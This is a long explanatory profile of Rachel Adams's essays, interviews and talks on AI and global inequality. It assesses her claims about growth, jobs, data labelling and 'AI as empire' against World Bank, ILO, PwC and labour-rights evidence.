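# Rachel Adams's interviews, essays and public talks on AI and global inequality

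## Who is Rachel Adams and where does she speak about AI?

Rachel Adams researches the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) and is the founding chief executive of the Global Center on AI Governance, a research organisation in South Africa. Polity published her book *The New Empire of AI: The Future of Global Inequality* in November 2024. Since then she has argued in essays, podcasts, broadcast interviews and talks that the way companies and states now build and own AI will widen the gap between rich and poor countries unless governments act.

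### Career and posts

Adams came to AI from the humanities and law. According to the World Economic Forum's profile page, *Rachel Adams*, her degrees are in English literature, international human rights law and philosophy. The University of Cape Town's *Dr Rachel Adams* lists two earlier books on related subjects, *Transparency: New Trajectories in Law* (2020) and *Human Rights and the Fourth Industrial Revolution in South Africa* (2021). She was lead author of the second.

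Before she founded the center, Adams was principal researcher at Research ICT Africa, a think tank that works on digital equality. *Rachel Adams*, a Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence profile from that period, shows her already leading the two projects that are now her center's flagships: an index of responsible AI and the African Observatory on Responsible AI, a programme of research, policy work and training. She was also writing a book on "the imperial forces at work in and through AI", so her idea of AI as empire predates the center.

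The Global Center on AI Governance describes the year to February 2026 as its second in its *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026), which puts its founding in 2024, but the Oxford Internet Institute's speaker page, *Dr. Rachel Adams*, gives 2023. The center has a team of 13, runs short courses with three South African universities and advises African governments and regulators. Adams was also one of the lead drafters of the African Union's Continental AI Strategy, so she helped write some of the policy she discusses in public.

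She has held university posts alongside this work. In May 2025, the United Nations Economic and Social Council's *Rachel Adams Bio* (2025) listed her as adjunct associate professor in law at the University of Cape Town and senior research fellow at the Leverhulme Centre, a Cambridge institute that studies AI's effects on society. In January 2026, Cambridge made her research professor and executive director of the Leverhulme Centre. In the announcement, the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Dr Rachel Adams*, she said she joined to help ensure that "the future of AI is shaped in the public interest". She also kept her role at the center in South Africa. Globethics' *Rachel Adams* lists both roles and an honorary post at Cape Town's Ethics Lab.

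Adams has advised UNESCO, the UN and the Gates Foundation. During the period covered by the annual report, she also took on roles with the UN Development Programme and a World Economic Forum council on data. She co-chaired the task team on education, science and the digital divide for South Africa's W20, the group that promotes women's interests to the G20 economies. She also contributed to a W20 policy brief, which estimated that digital inclusion could bring gains of more than $2 trillion across the G20.

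### The book, the index and some terms

In *The New Empire of AI* (2024), Adams accepts that AI could do a great deal of good, but argues that the biggest threat to that potential is growing inequality, because the gap is widening between the people who benefit from the technology and the people it subjugates. The University of Cape Town's *The Global Empire of AI* (2025) describes two further claims from the book's Cape Town launch. The first is that AI is a physical industry, although talk of a "cloud" hides this. It needs minerals, undersea cables, and data centers that use large amounts of energy and water, and all of these have owners. The second is that AI is a political project with a narrow idea of a worthwhile life, which values little besides productivity and efficiency. Adams uses the word "empire" for the resulting order, in which a few places decide whose knowledge, labour and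 values matter.

The Global Index on Responsible AI, which Adams leads, measures country by country how far the governance of AI respects human rights.

A few terms recur throughout this material. "Global South" means the poorer countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania. Adams and her center often write "Global Majority" for roughly the same countries, to stress that most of the world's people live there. "Compute" usually means the specialised chips, data centers and electricity needed to train and run AI models. "Data labelling" is the human work of tagging, ranking or filtering text, images and sound so that AI systems can learn from them. Adams has also spoken of "click work", which covers much of the same labour and is paid piecemeal through online platforms.

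### Essays, interviews and talks since 2024

Adams's commentary after the book's publication begins with a 20 November 2024 episode of the podcast *Conflict Tipping*. Her essay *AI Is Bad News for the Global South* (2024) followed on 17 December, apparently in the magazine *Foreign Policy*. In it, she predicted that global inequality would rise as countries with AI industries pulled ahead. In January 2025, she and Rosén, an employee of the American software company SAS, published a longer piece with a more hopeful title, *Constraint to Capability* (Rosén and Adams, 2025), in which they set out to "flip the narrative" on AI in the Global South.

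Three more essays followed in the autumn of 2025. The first two appeared in The Conversation, a site where academics write for general readers. On 17 September Adams and Leah Junck, the center's head of research, wrote about the finding that one in three South Africans had never heard of AI. The finding came from questions the center had added to a nationally representative survey of 3,095 people aged 16 and over. On 25 September Adams published a solo essay, in English and French, on five issues that African countries must tackle for digital equality. The third, "Africa and the Big Debates in AI," appeared on the center's website on 13 November.

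Adams's television interview with France 24 circulates without an exact date, but it almost certainly took place in February 2025. The presenter asks about "this summit in Paris", and Adams mentions the recent news about DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheaply trained model had just startled the industry. The Paris AI summit opened on 10 February 2025, according to Firstpost's *PM Modi warns of AI bias at Paris summit. What is it?* (2025). In under six minutes, Adams covered the threat to jobs, the poor conditions of click work, the dominance of the United States and China, and the case for backing local innovators. She said nobody precisely understands what AI will do to African labour markets, largely because so much work there is informal and AI products are designed for formal industries.

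The list of media coverage in the center's annual report also includes three later items, without naming the speakers. Adams speaks in two of them. One is UN Geneva's *AI x Multilateralism*, a conversation recorded for the UN's library in Geneva, which the center dates to 5 December 2025. In it, she discussed the UN's new scientific panel and its global dialogue on AI, and argued for treating AI infrastructure as a global commons. The other is *The global south demands a voice on AI at India summit* (2026), an article from the India AI Impact Summit of February 2026 by Devex, a news service for people who work in international development. The article quotes Adams at some length. "I don't see why the technology can't slow down," she said, and asked whose account of the pace of change everyone was listening to. The third item, a France 24 report of 20 February 2026 on how AI amplifies its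 users' biases, may feature a colleague instead, since at least six of the center's staff, including Adams, were in Delhi that week.

She also took part in the summit itself and may have spoken there. CUTS's daily bulletin *THE TALK* (2026) lists her among the participants in a session with officials from Indonesia, India, South Africa and Germany.

Reporters have begun to ask Adams about topics other than inequality. In late January 2026, Reuters covered a study of open models, which anyone can download and run. The researchers could read the standing instructions in about a quarter of the installations they observed, and judged that 7.5% of those could enable harmful activity. Adams, who writes about AI as empire, took a moderate position in an email quoted in Carrier Management's (2026) version of the story. She said that once a lab releases such a model, everyone involved, including the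 lab, shares responsibility for what follows.

| Date | Format | Item |
|---|---|---|
| 20 November 2024 | Podcast | *Conflict Tipping* |
| 17 December 2024 | Essay | *AI Is Bad News for the Global South*, apparently in *Foreign Policy* |
| January 2025 | Co-written paper | *Constraint to Capability*, by Rosén and Adams |
| About February 2025 | Television interview | France 24, at the time of the Paris AI summit |
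| Reported 20 March 2025 | Talk | Book launch at the University of Cape Town |
| 17 September 2025 | Essay, with Leah Junck | The Conversation, on public awareness of AI in South Africa |
| 25 September 2025 | Essay | The Conversation, on five issues for digital equality |
| 13 November 2025 | Essay | The center's website, "Africa and the Big Debates in AI" |
| 5 December 2025 | Recorded interview | UN Geneva |
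| 29 January 2026 | Emailed comment | Reuters, on the misuse of open models |
| February 2026 | Summit session | India AI Impact Summit, New Delhi |
| 24 February 2026 | Press interview | Devex |

A full list would probably be much longer, since the center counts more than 70 speaking engagements by its staff in one year.

### Who funds the center

Two public funders, Canada's International Development Research Centre and Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, pay for the center's three main projects: the Global Index, the African Observatory and a newer African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, which the center runs with the University of Cape Town. The money comes through their joint programme, Artificial Intelligence for Development (AI4D). AI4D's *Rachel Adams* lists her as a principal investigator of the Observatory. On France 24, Adams praised the programme as one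 of the "really powerful initiatives" on the continent and said she believed it was the largest fund of its kind in Africa. Its support for her own projects did not come up in that short exchange.

The Global Center on AI Governance also names the Gates Foundation, the philanthropy Luminate, the German development agency GIZ and South Africa's science department as funders. Its Gates-funded work grew out of a 2023 programme that gave more than $7.5 million to 50 projects using generative AI in low- and middle-income countries. A network of experts led by the center advised those projects on ethics and gender, and reported on whether the technology was useful and safe.

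The annual report lists Google and Meta as partners, not funders, but both commissioned work from the center. For Google, the center drafted model frameworks for data standards and for regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials of new technology. It also designed a training toolkit for Africa's data protection authorities, which regulate how companies, including Google, handle personal data. A course on the economics of AI in Africa first ran as a fully funded programme in partnership with Google. Meta's public policy team for Africa, the Middle East and Turkey commissioned a report on aligning the region's AI rules. In the year ahead, the center plans a series of events with Google on the priorities for South Africa's national AI policy, while it continues to help the South African government with its national AI strategy.

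Members of the center's international advisory board also link it to technology companies. Ololade Shyllon directs privacy and data policy for the same region at Meta, and Reggie Townsend heads the data ethics practice at SAS, the company behind *Constraint to Capability*.

Adams still criticises large technology companies. On France 24 she said she wanted African governments to help local firms "disrupt some of the market concentration of big tech", and AI to solve hard problems "rather than just help line the pockets of tech billionaires". In her message at the front of the annual report, she names Meta and Google among the partners with whom the center's research has grown, thanks its funders, and calls the center "rigorous, independent, globally connected". The center also commits to intellectual independence over "promotional or paid content" in its online magazine, The Algorithmic Review,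 but that commitment covers only the magazine. Neither Adams's message nor the descriptions of the Google and Meta projects explain what safeguards apply when a company commissions research, or discuss taking such work from firms whose power she criticises. The annual report also gives no amounts for individual funders or clients, so outsiders cannot work out how much of the center's income comes from the two companies.

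## Why does she expect AI to widen the gap between rich and poor countries?

Adams made her fullest economic case in her December 2024 essay, *AI Is Bad News for the Global South*. She argues that AI will raise growth mainly in the countries that build it and can readily use it in their industries. She suggests that it will do least for farming, Africa's largest sector. She adds that weak internet access and English-language design keep many people in poorer countries from using it well. Automation also lets rich countries bring home work they once sent abroad for cheaper labour, which is known as onshoring.

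The gap between rich and poor countries can widen because poor countries lose income, or because they gain it more slowly than rich ones. Adams does not always separate the two. She writes that much of the world will fall "further and further behind", which fits either, but also that AI threatens "the capacity of poorer nations to prosper", which suggests loss. The evidence for slower gains is much better than the evidence for loss.

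### The growth forecasts

For the size of AI's economic effect, Adams relies first on a forecast by the consulting firm PwC. In PwC's *Sizing the prize* (2017), the firm estimated that AI would add $15.7 trillion to the world economy in 2030. Adams reports that China, North America and Europe would receive 84% of this and Latin America 3%, while 8% would go to a block that PwC called "Africa, Oceania and other Asian markets". In dollars, 84% comes to about $13.2 trillion and 8% to about $1.3 trillion. (PwC's own figure for the block, which it also labels "rest of world", is $1.2 trillion. The difference is rounding.)

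| Region | Gain in 2030, trillions of dollars | Gain as a percentage of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| China | 7.0 | 26.1 |
| North America | 3.7 | 14.5 |
| Southern Europe | 0.7 | 11.5 |
| Developed Asia | 0.9 | 10.4 |
| Northern Europe | 1.8 | 9.9 |
| Rest of world | 1.2 | 5.6 |
| Latin America | 0.5 | 5.4 |

The percentages of GDP are more useful here than the shares of the total because, if AI does not change how many people live in a region, income per person rises by the same percentage as GDP. Suppose that without AI the average income in 2030 would be $60,000 in North America and $3,000 in the "rest of world" block. PwC's percentages would add $8,700 in North America and $168 in the "rest of world". Both groups are better off, but the North American income goes from 20 times the other to almost 22 times. The ratio grows by about 8% whatever the starting incomes. Adams can therefore fairly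 cite PwC to support her claim that the gap will widen, but not to show that poorer countries will lose in absolute terms, because PwC expected every region to benefit.

Two features of the forecast weaken it as evidence about rich and poor countries. First, more than half of the $13.2 trillion would go to China, where average income is still well below North America's, so on PwC's numbers AI would narrow the gap between them. Adams counts China among the winners because it builds AI. Second, the 8% block combines Africa with Australia and most of Asia, so it gives no separate figure for Africa.

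PwC said it expected smaller gains in developing countries because it assumed they would adopt AI much more slowly. The forecast is therefore not separate evidence that slow adoption will hold them back. It also predates the release of ChatGPT by five years.

Newer work reaches similar conclusions, though. In its *World Development Report 2026* (2026), a book-length study of AI in developing countries, the World Bank expects AI to raise productivity much less in emerging and developing economies than in advanced ones if exposure to AI and adoption stay at current levels. But its chief economist, Indermit Gill, writes in the foreword that even the worst-case estimates put potential growth in developing economies above its dismal average for the early 2020s. The UN Development Programme is more pessimistic. In its report on Asia and the Pacific, as summarised by Primus (2026) in *Why Africa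 Needs an Ubuntu-Inspired AI Framework*, it warns that AI will probably increase inequality between and within countries unless governments deliberately act to prevent it.

Investment in building AI is far more lopsided than any of these forecasts. *AI risks making global inequality worse* (Kraus, 2025) reports Atlantic Council figures showing that the G7 countries received more than 80% of private AI investment in 2024, China 6% and all of Africa 0.05%. Of more than 2,000 newly funded AI companies, nine were African. The World Bank projects that five American companies will spend about $775 billion on AI infrastructure and other capital in 2026, or 1.8 times South Africa's GDP. These numbers are good evidence about who will own AI and profit from selling it, but weaker evidence about who will gain from using it, because the countries that benefited most from earlier technologies such as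 electricity were not always the ones that invented them.

### Farming

Adams cites an estimate by the consulting firm McKinsey that generative AI, which produces text, images and code, could add up to $4.4 trillion a year to the world economy. She says McKinsey expected the most growth in high-tech industries, banking and retail, and the least in agriculture, which more Africans depend on for a living than any other sector.

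She qualifies this by noting that McKinsey made its estimates early, when little was known about AI on small farms. Since then, she says, a researcher at Sokoine University of Agriculture in Tanzania has been building an app that advises farmers on crop diseases, yields and markets, and a laboratory in Ghana has been working on tools to detect unsafe food. She judged such projects still too limited to show whether AI would transform African economies.

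Some later results are better than McKinsey's ranking would suggest. According to the World Bank, AI weather forecasts in the Indian state of Telangana led some smallholders to spend up to a third more on their farms and saved others up to $560 each. Nuru, a phone app that works offline, identified diseased leaves better than agricultural advisers did. But the bank also acknowledges that definitive evidence of AI speeding up growth or improving services at scale is hard to find. Adams made a similar point in 2024.

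Dependence on farming also counts against her later argument about jobs. Generative AI mostly does office work, so an economy with many farms and few offices has less to gain from it but also fewer jobs to lose. Gill gives this as a reason to expect fewer mass job losses in poorer countries.

### Who can use AI

Adams's argument about access is the best supported of the four. She writes that only 25% of people in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable internet access, and that African women are an estimated 32% less likely than men to use mobile internet. Those who do get online find products that American companies built largely from English-language data, and local developers must put in at least twice the effort to make them work.

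The World Bank has since documented several such mismatches. In Nigeria, a medical tool trained on rich-country data recommended far too many laboratory tests. Elsewhere, a tool that screens for diabetic eye disease rejected more than a fifth of the images nurses took, because the lighting in their clinics differed from that in its training images.

Use of AI is also very uneven. By April 2025, nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT, compared with 5.8% in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income countries. The World Bank also cites data from Anthropic, the company behind the AI assistant Claude, showing that usage scores in poorer countries are about a tenth of those in high-income ones. The ChatGPT percentages count only people who are online, so lack of internet access cannot explain the whole difference.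 Firms in the bank's surveys most often blamed a lack of information and money. Literacy matters too, as 89% of ten-year-olds in sub-Saharan Africa cannot read and understand a simple text.

However, AI has spread faster than any earlier technology of comparable reach. Lower-income countries waited about 80 years for the steam engine and 20 for computers and the internet, but middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. In six developing countries that the bank surveyed, one in five small firms already uses a chatbot, a little below the American share. Most of that use is for basic tasks such as searching for information, writing and translating.

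Cheap open models have removed part of the barrier since Adams wrote. A developer in Nairobi can now build a product on DeepSeek, Qwen or Llama without spending billions on training a model, but the customer still needs a device, electricity and usually a connection. Small, narrow tools can work with less. Nuru runs offline, and Rori, a mathematics tutor in Ghana, works by text message on basic phones. Using Rori for two half-hour sessions a week over eight months gave students nearly a full year's worth of learning, at about five dollars each. So weak internet blocks fewer uses of AI than Adams's 25% figure might suggest, but it remains a serious obstacle to the general-purpose assistants that help office workers most.

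### The tutoring trial in Sierra Leone

A larger classroom experiment shows how much a school may need before such an assistant becomes useful. Ghahramani (2026) announced the results for Google DeepMind on 9 June 2026 in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*. The trial covered 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes at 12 junior secondary schools. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly assigned half the classes to use Google's Gemini as a tutor in two of their four weekly lessons for eight weeks. The other classes continued as usual.

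*Teaching with Gemini* (LearnLM Team at Google and Fab AI, 2026) reports that the tutored classes gained 0.26 standard deviations more than the others. That would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile, and the team equates it with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries. The confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect could be very small or nearly twice as large. Google supplied the product and helped run the study, but an outside firm, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote and scored the tests without knowing which students had used Gemini.

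The result offers evidence both for and against Adams's claim about access. A mainstream American product helped children in one of the world's poorest countries, which is hard to reconcile with her statement that such tools are often "useless, inaccurate, and biased" outside the West. But each school had one tablet or desktop computer for every two students, and a full-time monitor who charged the devices and fixed faults. Teachers had a day of training and planned every lesson. Most schools in the region have nothing like this. According to the World Bank, 32% of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa lack regular electricity and 68% lack consistent internet access.

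Students who started out stronger also gained more. The team estimates that a student who started one standard deviation above the average would gain about 0.45, and one who started one standard deviation below it only about 0.06. The team acknowledges that new educational technology often widens gaps in achievement. But these gaps are within a classroom, and Adams's essay is mainly about inequality between countries. If Sierra Leone could afford to offer the same lessons everywhere, its average might well catch up with that of richer countries even as the gaps among its own students widened.

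### Jobs and onshoring

Adams's case that poorer countries will actually lose income depends on the last step of her argument. She describes "a new race to the bottom" in which machines undercut even the cheapest workers. For example, a bank might pay a call center in a poorer country to answer its customers. If a chatbot can do this for less, the bank ends the contract and the poorer country loses those wages. The rich country may gain few jobs, because the savings go to the bank and the company that sells the chatbot.

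For this step, Adams cites a World Bank estimate that generative AI puts up to 5% of jobs in Latin America and the Caribbean at risk of full automation. The World Bank's *Generative AI and Jobs in Latin America and the Caribbean* gives a range of 2–5% for these jobs, and 8–14% for jobs that AI could make more productive. Adams leaves out the second range. She also leaves out the finding that gaps in digital access prevent up to half of the jobs that could benefit, about 17 million, from doing so, which would have supported her argument.

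Both ranges count jobs that AI could affect, whether the employer serves local or foreign customers, so neither measures onshoring. The World Bank offers more direct support. It warns that countries with large outsourcing industries face growing pressure, and finds that generative AI is changing jobs in South Asia, especially at globally connected firms. Yet it also finds that ChatGPT has displaced far more workers in high-income countries than in poorer ones, and that employment in developing countries has risen in the sectors most exposed to AI. Onshoring is a real danger for places that depend on call centers and back-office work, but there is little sign so far that it is happening across the Global South.

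The newest global estimates also look better for poorer countries than one would expect from her essay. In *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026), the World Bank estimates that 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries are at risk of automation, against 14.2% in high-income countries. AI could make 16.2% of jobs in developing economies meaningfully more productive, close to the 18.7% in rich ones. For every job at risk, developing countries have between three and four that could benefit, while rich countries have little more than one. In his foreword, Gill gives a much higher risk for rich countries, over a third of jobs, so the exact levels deserve some caution.

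Those benefits may not arrive, however. *Disruption without Dividend* (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026) combined estimates of which occupations AI can affect with data on which workers have internet access. It found that people in jobs AI could automate are usually online already, even in low-income countries, so employers could replace them fairly quickly. Many of those whose work AI could improve lack an adequate connection. Poorer countries may therefore experience the disruption before the productivity gains. The International Labour Organization (ILO), which produced the paper with the World Bank, says it covers 135 countries and about two-thirds of global employment. These findings support Adams's conclusion better than her own onshoring argument does, and they do not depend on work moving back to rich countries.

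Adams names people with less education and fewer skills as most at risk. Gmyrek and colleagues instead find the threat concentrated in office jobs, which make up a disproportionate share of the good jobs in poorer countries and have historically helped women into paid work. This finding fits her separate warnings about women and the rising middle class much better than her claim about the least skilled.

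In the essay, Adams wrote that AI "is set to drive many millions of people" into insecure work. She was more careful on France 24 television a couple of months later, where she said that nobody knows the overall effect in Africa, but still named women and people with the fewest formal skills as the most likely to lose work. She added that platform jobs, such as driving for Uber or click work for AI companies, would not be a route out of poverty. Her caution about the overall effect was right. Gmyrek and colleagues found that workers in developing countries do far fewer analytical tasks than workers in the same occupation elsewhere, so standard measures overstate how much AI can change their jobs, for better or worse.

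### Payal Arora's case for optimism

Payal Arora, a digital anthropologist at Utrecht University who wrote *From Pessimism to Promise*, thinks pessimism about AI is itself harmful. "Pessimism is a privilege for those who can afford to despair", she told the development magazine D+C in an interview titled *Why the Global South can't afford tech pessimism*. She wants critics to compare AI with what people actually have. A child whose parents never went to school and cannot pay for a tutor gets some help from a chatbot, even one that makes mistakes. Women in Afghanistan, whom the Taliban have shut out of schools and public life, can use one to study and to feel heard. Arora sees the popularity of these tools as a sign that schools and health services are failing people, and would rather improve the tools and reform the institutions than debate bans.

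Arora does not mention Adams, and they agree on a good deal. Both object to the concentration of power in a few companies and to the absence of the Global South's languages and accents from AI systems. Arora's laboratory in Utrecht and Adams's center both work with Google.

Adams has a good reply to Arora on inequality. Arora's examples are about what individuals gain today, and a student in Accra can benefit from a chatbot while Ghana falls further behind the United States, as in PwC's forecast. The people in these examples also have phones and internet connections, which many of the poorest people lack. Arora's point about usefulness is harder for Adams to answer. According to the World Bank, more than half the users of ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini in 2025 were in developing countries, and they would be unlikely to keep using tools that didn't help them.

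## Why does she call AI a new form of empire?

Adams calls AI a new form of empire because she sees it as continuing the way European powers ran their colonies. In her account, poorer countries are already part of the AI economy, but on unfavourable terms. They supply much of the data, labour, minerals, energy and water the industry needs, while the owners, the profits and the decisions are mostly elsewhere. The finished products also bring with them one view of what counts as knowledge and a good life.

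The written accounts of Adams's talks and interviews on this subject are mostly in other people's words. Laura May, who hosts the Conflict Tipping podcast, summarised their conversation in the notes to *The New Empire of AI with Dr Rachel Adams* (2024), and the wording about supply chains that "echo historical patterns of extraction and exploitation" is hers. The account of the book launch by the University of Cape Town's EthicsLab mixes Adams's argument with the lab's own reflections.

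Her own wording is often milder. Apart from the title of her book, the words "empire" and "colonial" do not appear in her December 2024 essay, so its economic case does not depend on the comparison. Rosén and Adams, with Selamawit Engida Abdella of Adams's center as third author, come closer. They describe reliance on foreign computing as an echo of "historical patterns of external dependency, now amplified through digital means". (The version now online also discusses events from later in 2025.)

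The launch account describes her comparison in the most detail. Colonial officials sorted people by race and ruled them through those categories, and states and companies now sort people with algorithms. Empires also joined states to private companies. They presented themselves as civilising missions, much as AI's promoters present it as the one technology that can end poverty, cure disease and fix the climate. Adams urged her audience to be sceptical of these promises. She also linked warnings that AI could threaten humanity's existence to the contest between the United States and China, but the account gives no evidence for that link.

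### Data

Rosén and Adams object to foreign firms controlling the collection, storage and sale of data from the Global South. Suppose a foreign company wants to improve its facial recognition software. It hires a contractor, who pays people in Nairobi a small sum for each photograph. The company keeps the photographs, trains its model on them and sells the software, perhaps to a Kenyan bank. The people photographed get nothing from those sales, and a Kenyan start-up with a rival product cannot use the photographs.

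Some Kenyan workers describe something like the start of this chain. In Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenyan data labellers make modern slavery allegations against AI company Appen*, they say Appen offered them a few cents for photos of children. Appen, whose clients have included Microsoft, Apple, Meta, Google and Amazon, replied with a statement about how it treats its global workforce. MIT Technology Review's *Artificial intelligence is creating a new colonial world order* (2022) points to surveillance tools in South Africa that depend on data about people's faces and behaviour. These cases are evidence that data extraction happens, but they do not show how common it is or how much the data is worth.

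Another of Adams's complaints is hard to reconcile with this one. Swahili has more than 200 million speakers but hardly appears in AI training data, according to Rosén and Adams, and only about 1,500 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages have enough digital material. Companies cannot have taken much text from people whose languages barely appear in their training data. They took far more from English speakers, usually without asking or paying them either. So for written text, neglect has so far been a bigger problem for Swahili speakers than extraction. That could change, because a company that wants a model to speak good Swahili needs Swahili text and recordings, and governments can still influence the terms on which it gets them.

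The language gap is also the best evidence for Adams's claim about worldviews. A model that learned mostly from English will answer a Yoruba speaker's question about family or land largely from what English-language writers thought worth recording. But this doesn't show how the model affects people, since someone can use a chatbot to write emails without adopting the view of a good life reflected in its answers.

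### Data labelling

The evidence is much stronger for labour. An AI company typically sets the task and the budget, then hires a contractor to employ the people who label data or remove violent posts. Tech Policy Press' *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* reports that when workers in Kenya complained, Meta said its contractor, Sama, was the employer, and Sama said it complied with Kenyan law. But Kenya has no law on data annotation work (AFP, 2025). Each company can therefore say it has met its obligations while the worker still has a bad job.

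Fairwork (2025), a research project at the Oxford Internet Institute, examined Sama's operations in Kenya and Uganda. Sama markets itself as an ethical company and employs more than 3,000 people in Kenya and about 300 in Uganda. Fairwork gave it three out of ten. Sama paid workers on time and above the legal minimum. From August 2025 its lowest salary in Kenya was 30,805 shillings a month, or about $238, which is a little under $1.40 an hour for a 40-hour week. Sama said it used a standard method for estimating a living wage, but Sama left dependants out of the food costs, so its pay was below independent estimates of what a family needs. Some workers said they lived "hand to mouth" or relied on loans.

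Sama's contracts were clear but offered little security. New workers spent up to ten days on a training contract, then moved to a fixed-term contract that lasted as long as their project. As of October 2025, Sama had no permanent contracts, even for people who had worked there for several years. Workers also reported not being paid for time spent on meetings, corrections and even wellness sessions. Sama changed its overtime policy after Fairwork raised this.

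Sama's score fell from five in 2023 to three in 2025, but conditions did not necessarily get worse. In 2023 Fairwork gave some points for promises, while in 2025 it counted only what Sama had put into practice. It found some improvements, but could not confirm that the company had carried out seven of its 24 earlier commitments. Sama refused access to its sites and a company-wide survey, so Fairwork interviewed 32 workers it had found through unions, other contacts and social media, and unhappy workers may have been more likely to come forward. But Sama had invited the first assessment in 2023, and companies that never agree to one could well be worse.

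Some of the work also harms the people who do it. A Kenyan labeller told AFP that colleagues must zoom in on dead people's wounds and draw outlines around them. In 404 Media's *AI Is African Intelligence*, a man who had done the human work behind AI sex bots described insomnia and post-traumatic stress. He is now secretary general of the Data Labelers Association, a Kenyan workers' group. AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya's Content Moderators* includes testimony that moderators could lose money for missing automated targets, even when a post was hard to judge. Sama stopped moderating content in March 2023, so the lawsuits over that work concern the period before then.

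Kenya is the best-documented case, but not the only one. AFP also quoted Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan who labels data for five platforms, as saying, "We're like ghosts."

### Minerals, water and electricity

Adams's environmental claim covers the whole life of AI equipment. Miners dig up the minerals, often in the Global South, and manufacturers turn them into chips and devices. Data centers use electricity and water to run this equipment, and traders ship much of the waste back to poorer countries.

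Rosén and Adams cite an estimate that data centers used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world total. AI used only part of this, but its share is growing fastest. They also write that cooling takes about two litres of water per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, a 100-megawatt data center running at full power would need 4.8 million litres a day, which could matter a great deal to farmers in a dry region.

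Rosén and Adams add that these burdens often fall most heavily on emerging economies. That is not yet true of electricity and cooling water in Africa, which has less than 1% of the world's data center capacity. The claim is stronger for mining and waste. Cobalt mining in Congo uses a lot of water and can pollute local supplies. AI servers often last only two or three years, and informal workers, including children, breathe toxic fumes as they take old electronics apart. But cobalt goes mainly into batteries for phones and cars, and electronic waste comes from many kinds of devices. Rosén and Adams do not estimate how much of either problem comes from AI.

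Others make the same argument in economic terms. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) counts AI's hardware, power, water and waste as part of an "ecologically unequal exchange", in which poorer countries give up more resources and suffer more damage than the trade makes up for. It draws on earlier research and does not quantify AI's share. Greenhouse gas emissions are a simpler case because they warm the planet wherever the data center is, and many poor countries are among the least able to cope.

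### How far the comparison holds

Academic reviews of Adams's book seem scarce, so the closest thing to a scholarly test is other research on the same idea. *Decolonial AI* (2020) defends the colonial comparison and treats any discussion of AI and power that omits colonial history as incomplete. But it also warns against grand historical stories of injustice and against speaking for the oppressed. *Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a study of data work in four countries, finds echoes of colonial trade in offshoring but concludes that today's dependencies "are not straightforward reproductions" of imperial rule.

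AI does resemble empire in that poorer countries export cheap inputs and buy back expensive products, while people far away make the important decisions. For example, a labeller in Nairobi whose contract is tied to a project can lose her job when the foreign client ends that project, without ever dealing with the client.

AI companies also differ from past empires in important ways. Adams accepts that they have not conquered anyone, and MIT Technology Review notes that they do not rely on mass slavery. Data labellers earn wages and can organise. The Data Labelers Association had about 800 members in late 2025, and 35 Kenyan workers have gone to court over a bill that could limit outsourcing companies' liability for abuses.

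Local governments and firms also want this business. According to Fairwork, Kenya's President Ruto has promised a million jobs in IT-enabled services. Kenyan officials celebrated a $10 million pledge that would bring 2,000 jobs from ADEC Innovations, an outsourcing company based in the Philippines. The Philippines is itself a former colony, so the money does not always come from the old imperial powers. Kallot (2025), who founded the data company Amini, expects the real AI revolution to happen in cities such as Accra and Nairobi, not in Silicon Valley. Many ordinary Kenyans already use AI. The Pulitzer Center cites a survey in which 42.1% of the country's internet users had used ChatGPT in the past month, the highest share in the world.

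Adams could rightly reply that colonial rulers also paid workers and governed through local elites. But a colony could not refuse the arrangement, while Kenya's parliament can pass a labour law for data workers. It has instead considered the bill that those 35 workers oppose. Fear of losing investors may explain this, which would support Adams's point about dependence. It may also be a choice for which Kenyan politicians are responsible, and the word "empire" makes their role easy to overlook. In an interview for the AI Now Institute, Joan Kinyua, the founding president of the Data Labelers Association, blamed both technology companies and politicians who chase foreign investment.

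The word "empire" also suggests intent. At the launch, Adams said that European colonialism had created an unequal world deliberately. The evidence on labelling and mining points instead to companies that want cheap inputs and do not have to pay for the damage. The difference may matter little to a labeller, but it means that binding rules on pay and pollution could prevent much of the harm, even if nobody in Silicon Valley changes their worldview.

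The journalist Karen Hao uses the same word in *Empire of AI*, which came out about six months after Adams's book and tells the story through OpenAI. In Green European Journal's *Toppling the AI Empire*, Hao says she chose the word because she looks at how companies produce AI as well as at the finished technology. Adams starts instead from countries and their colonial past. Dessewffy, in *Too early to tell*, shares many of Hao's worries but argues that AI's future form is far from certain. The same objection applies to Adams, since cheap open models and small African ones could reduce the dependence she describes. Adams may address this in her next book, which the Connected Life Conference describes as a follow-up on AI, development and geopolitics.

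### Lost jobs and bad jobs

Adams warns that AI both takes outsourced jobs away from poorer countries and creates bad jobs there. When a chatbot replaces a call-center worker in Nairobi, its maker may still need people in the city to rate its answers. If the call-center worker applies for that work, the contractor has more applicants and less reason to raise pay, so the loss of outsourced jobs can make the bad jobs worse. So far, though, there is much stronger evidence that AI creates bad jobs than that it takes outsourced jobs away.

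The same people can also suffer both. In Radio Generation's *Mutemi*, the Kenyan lawyer Mercy Mutemi says Sama gave notice that it would dismiss about 1,000 data workers, nearly a third of the Kenyan workforce that Fairwork reported. Mutemi objects only to how companies organise the work, not to Kenya's part in the industry.

The remedy is less clear. Nearly 12% of young Kenyans are unemployed, so a job at $238 a month can be better than the alternatives and still pay too little. If Kenya alone raises standards, contractors may move the work to a cheaper country. Common standards across countries would make moving less attractive, but they would also strengthen the incentive to automate the work.

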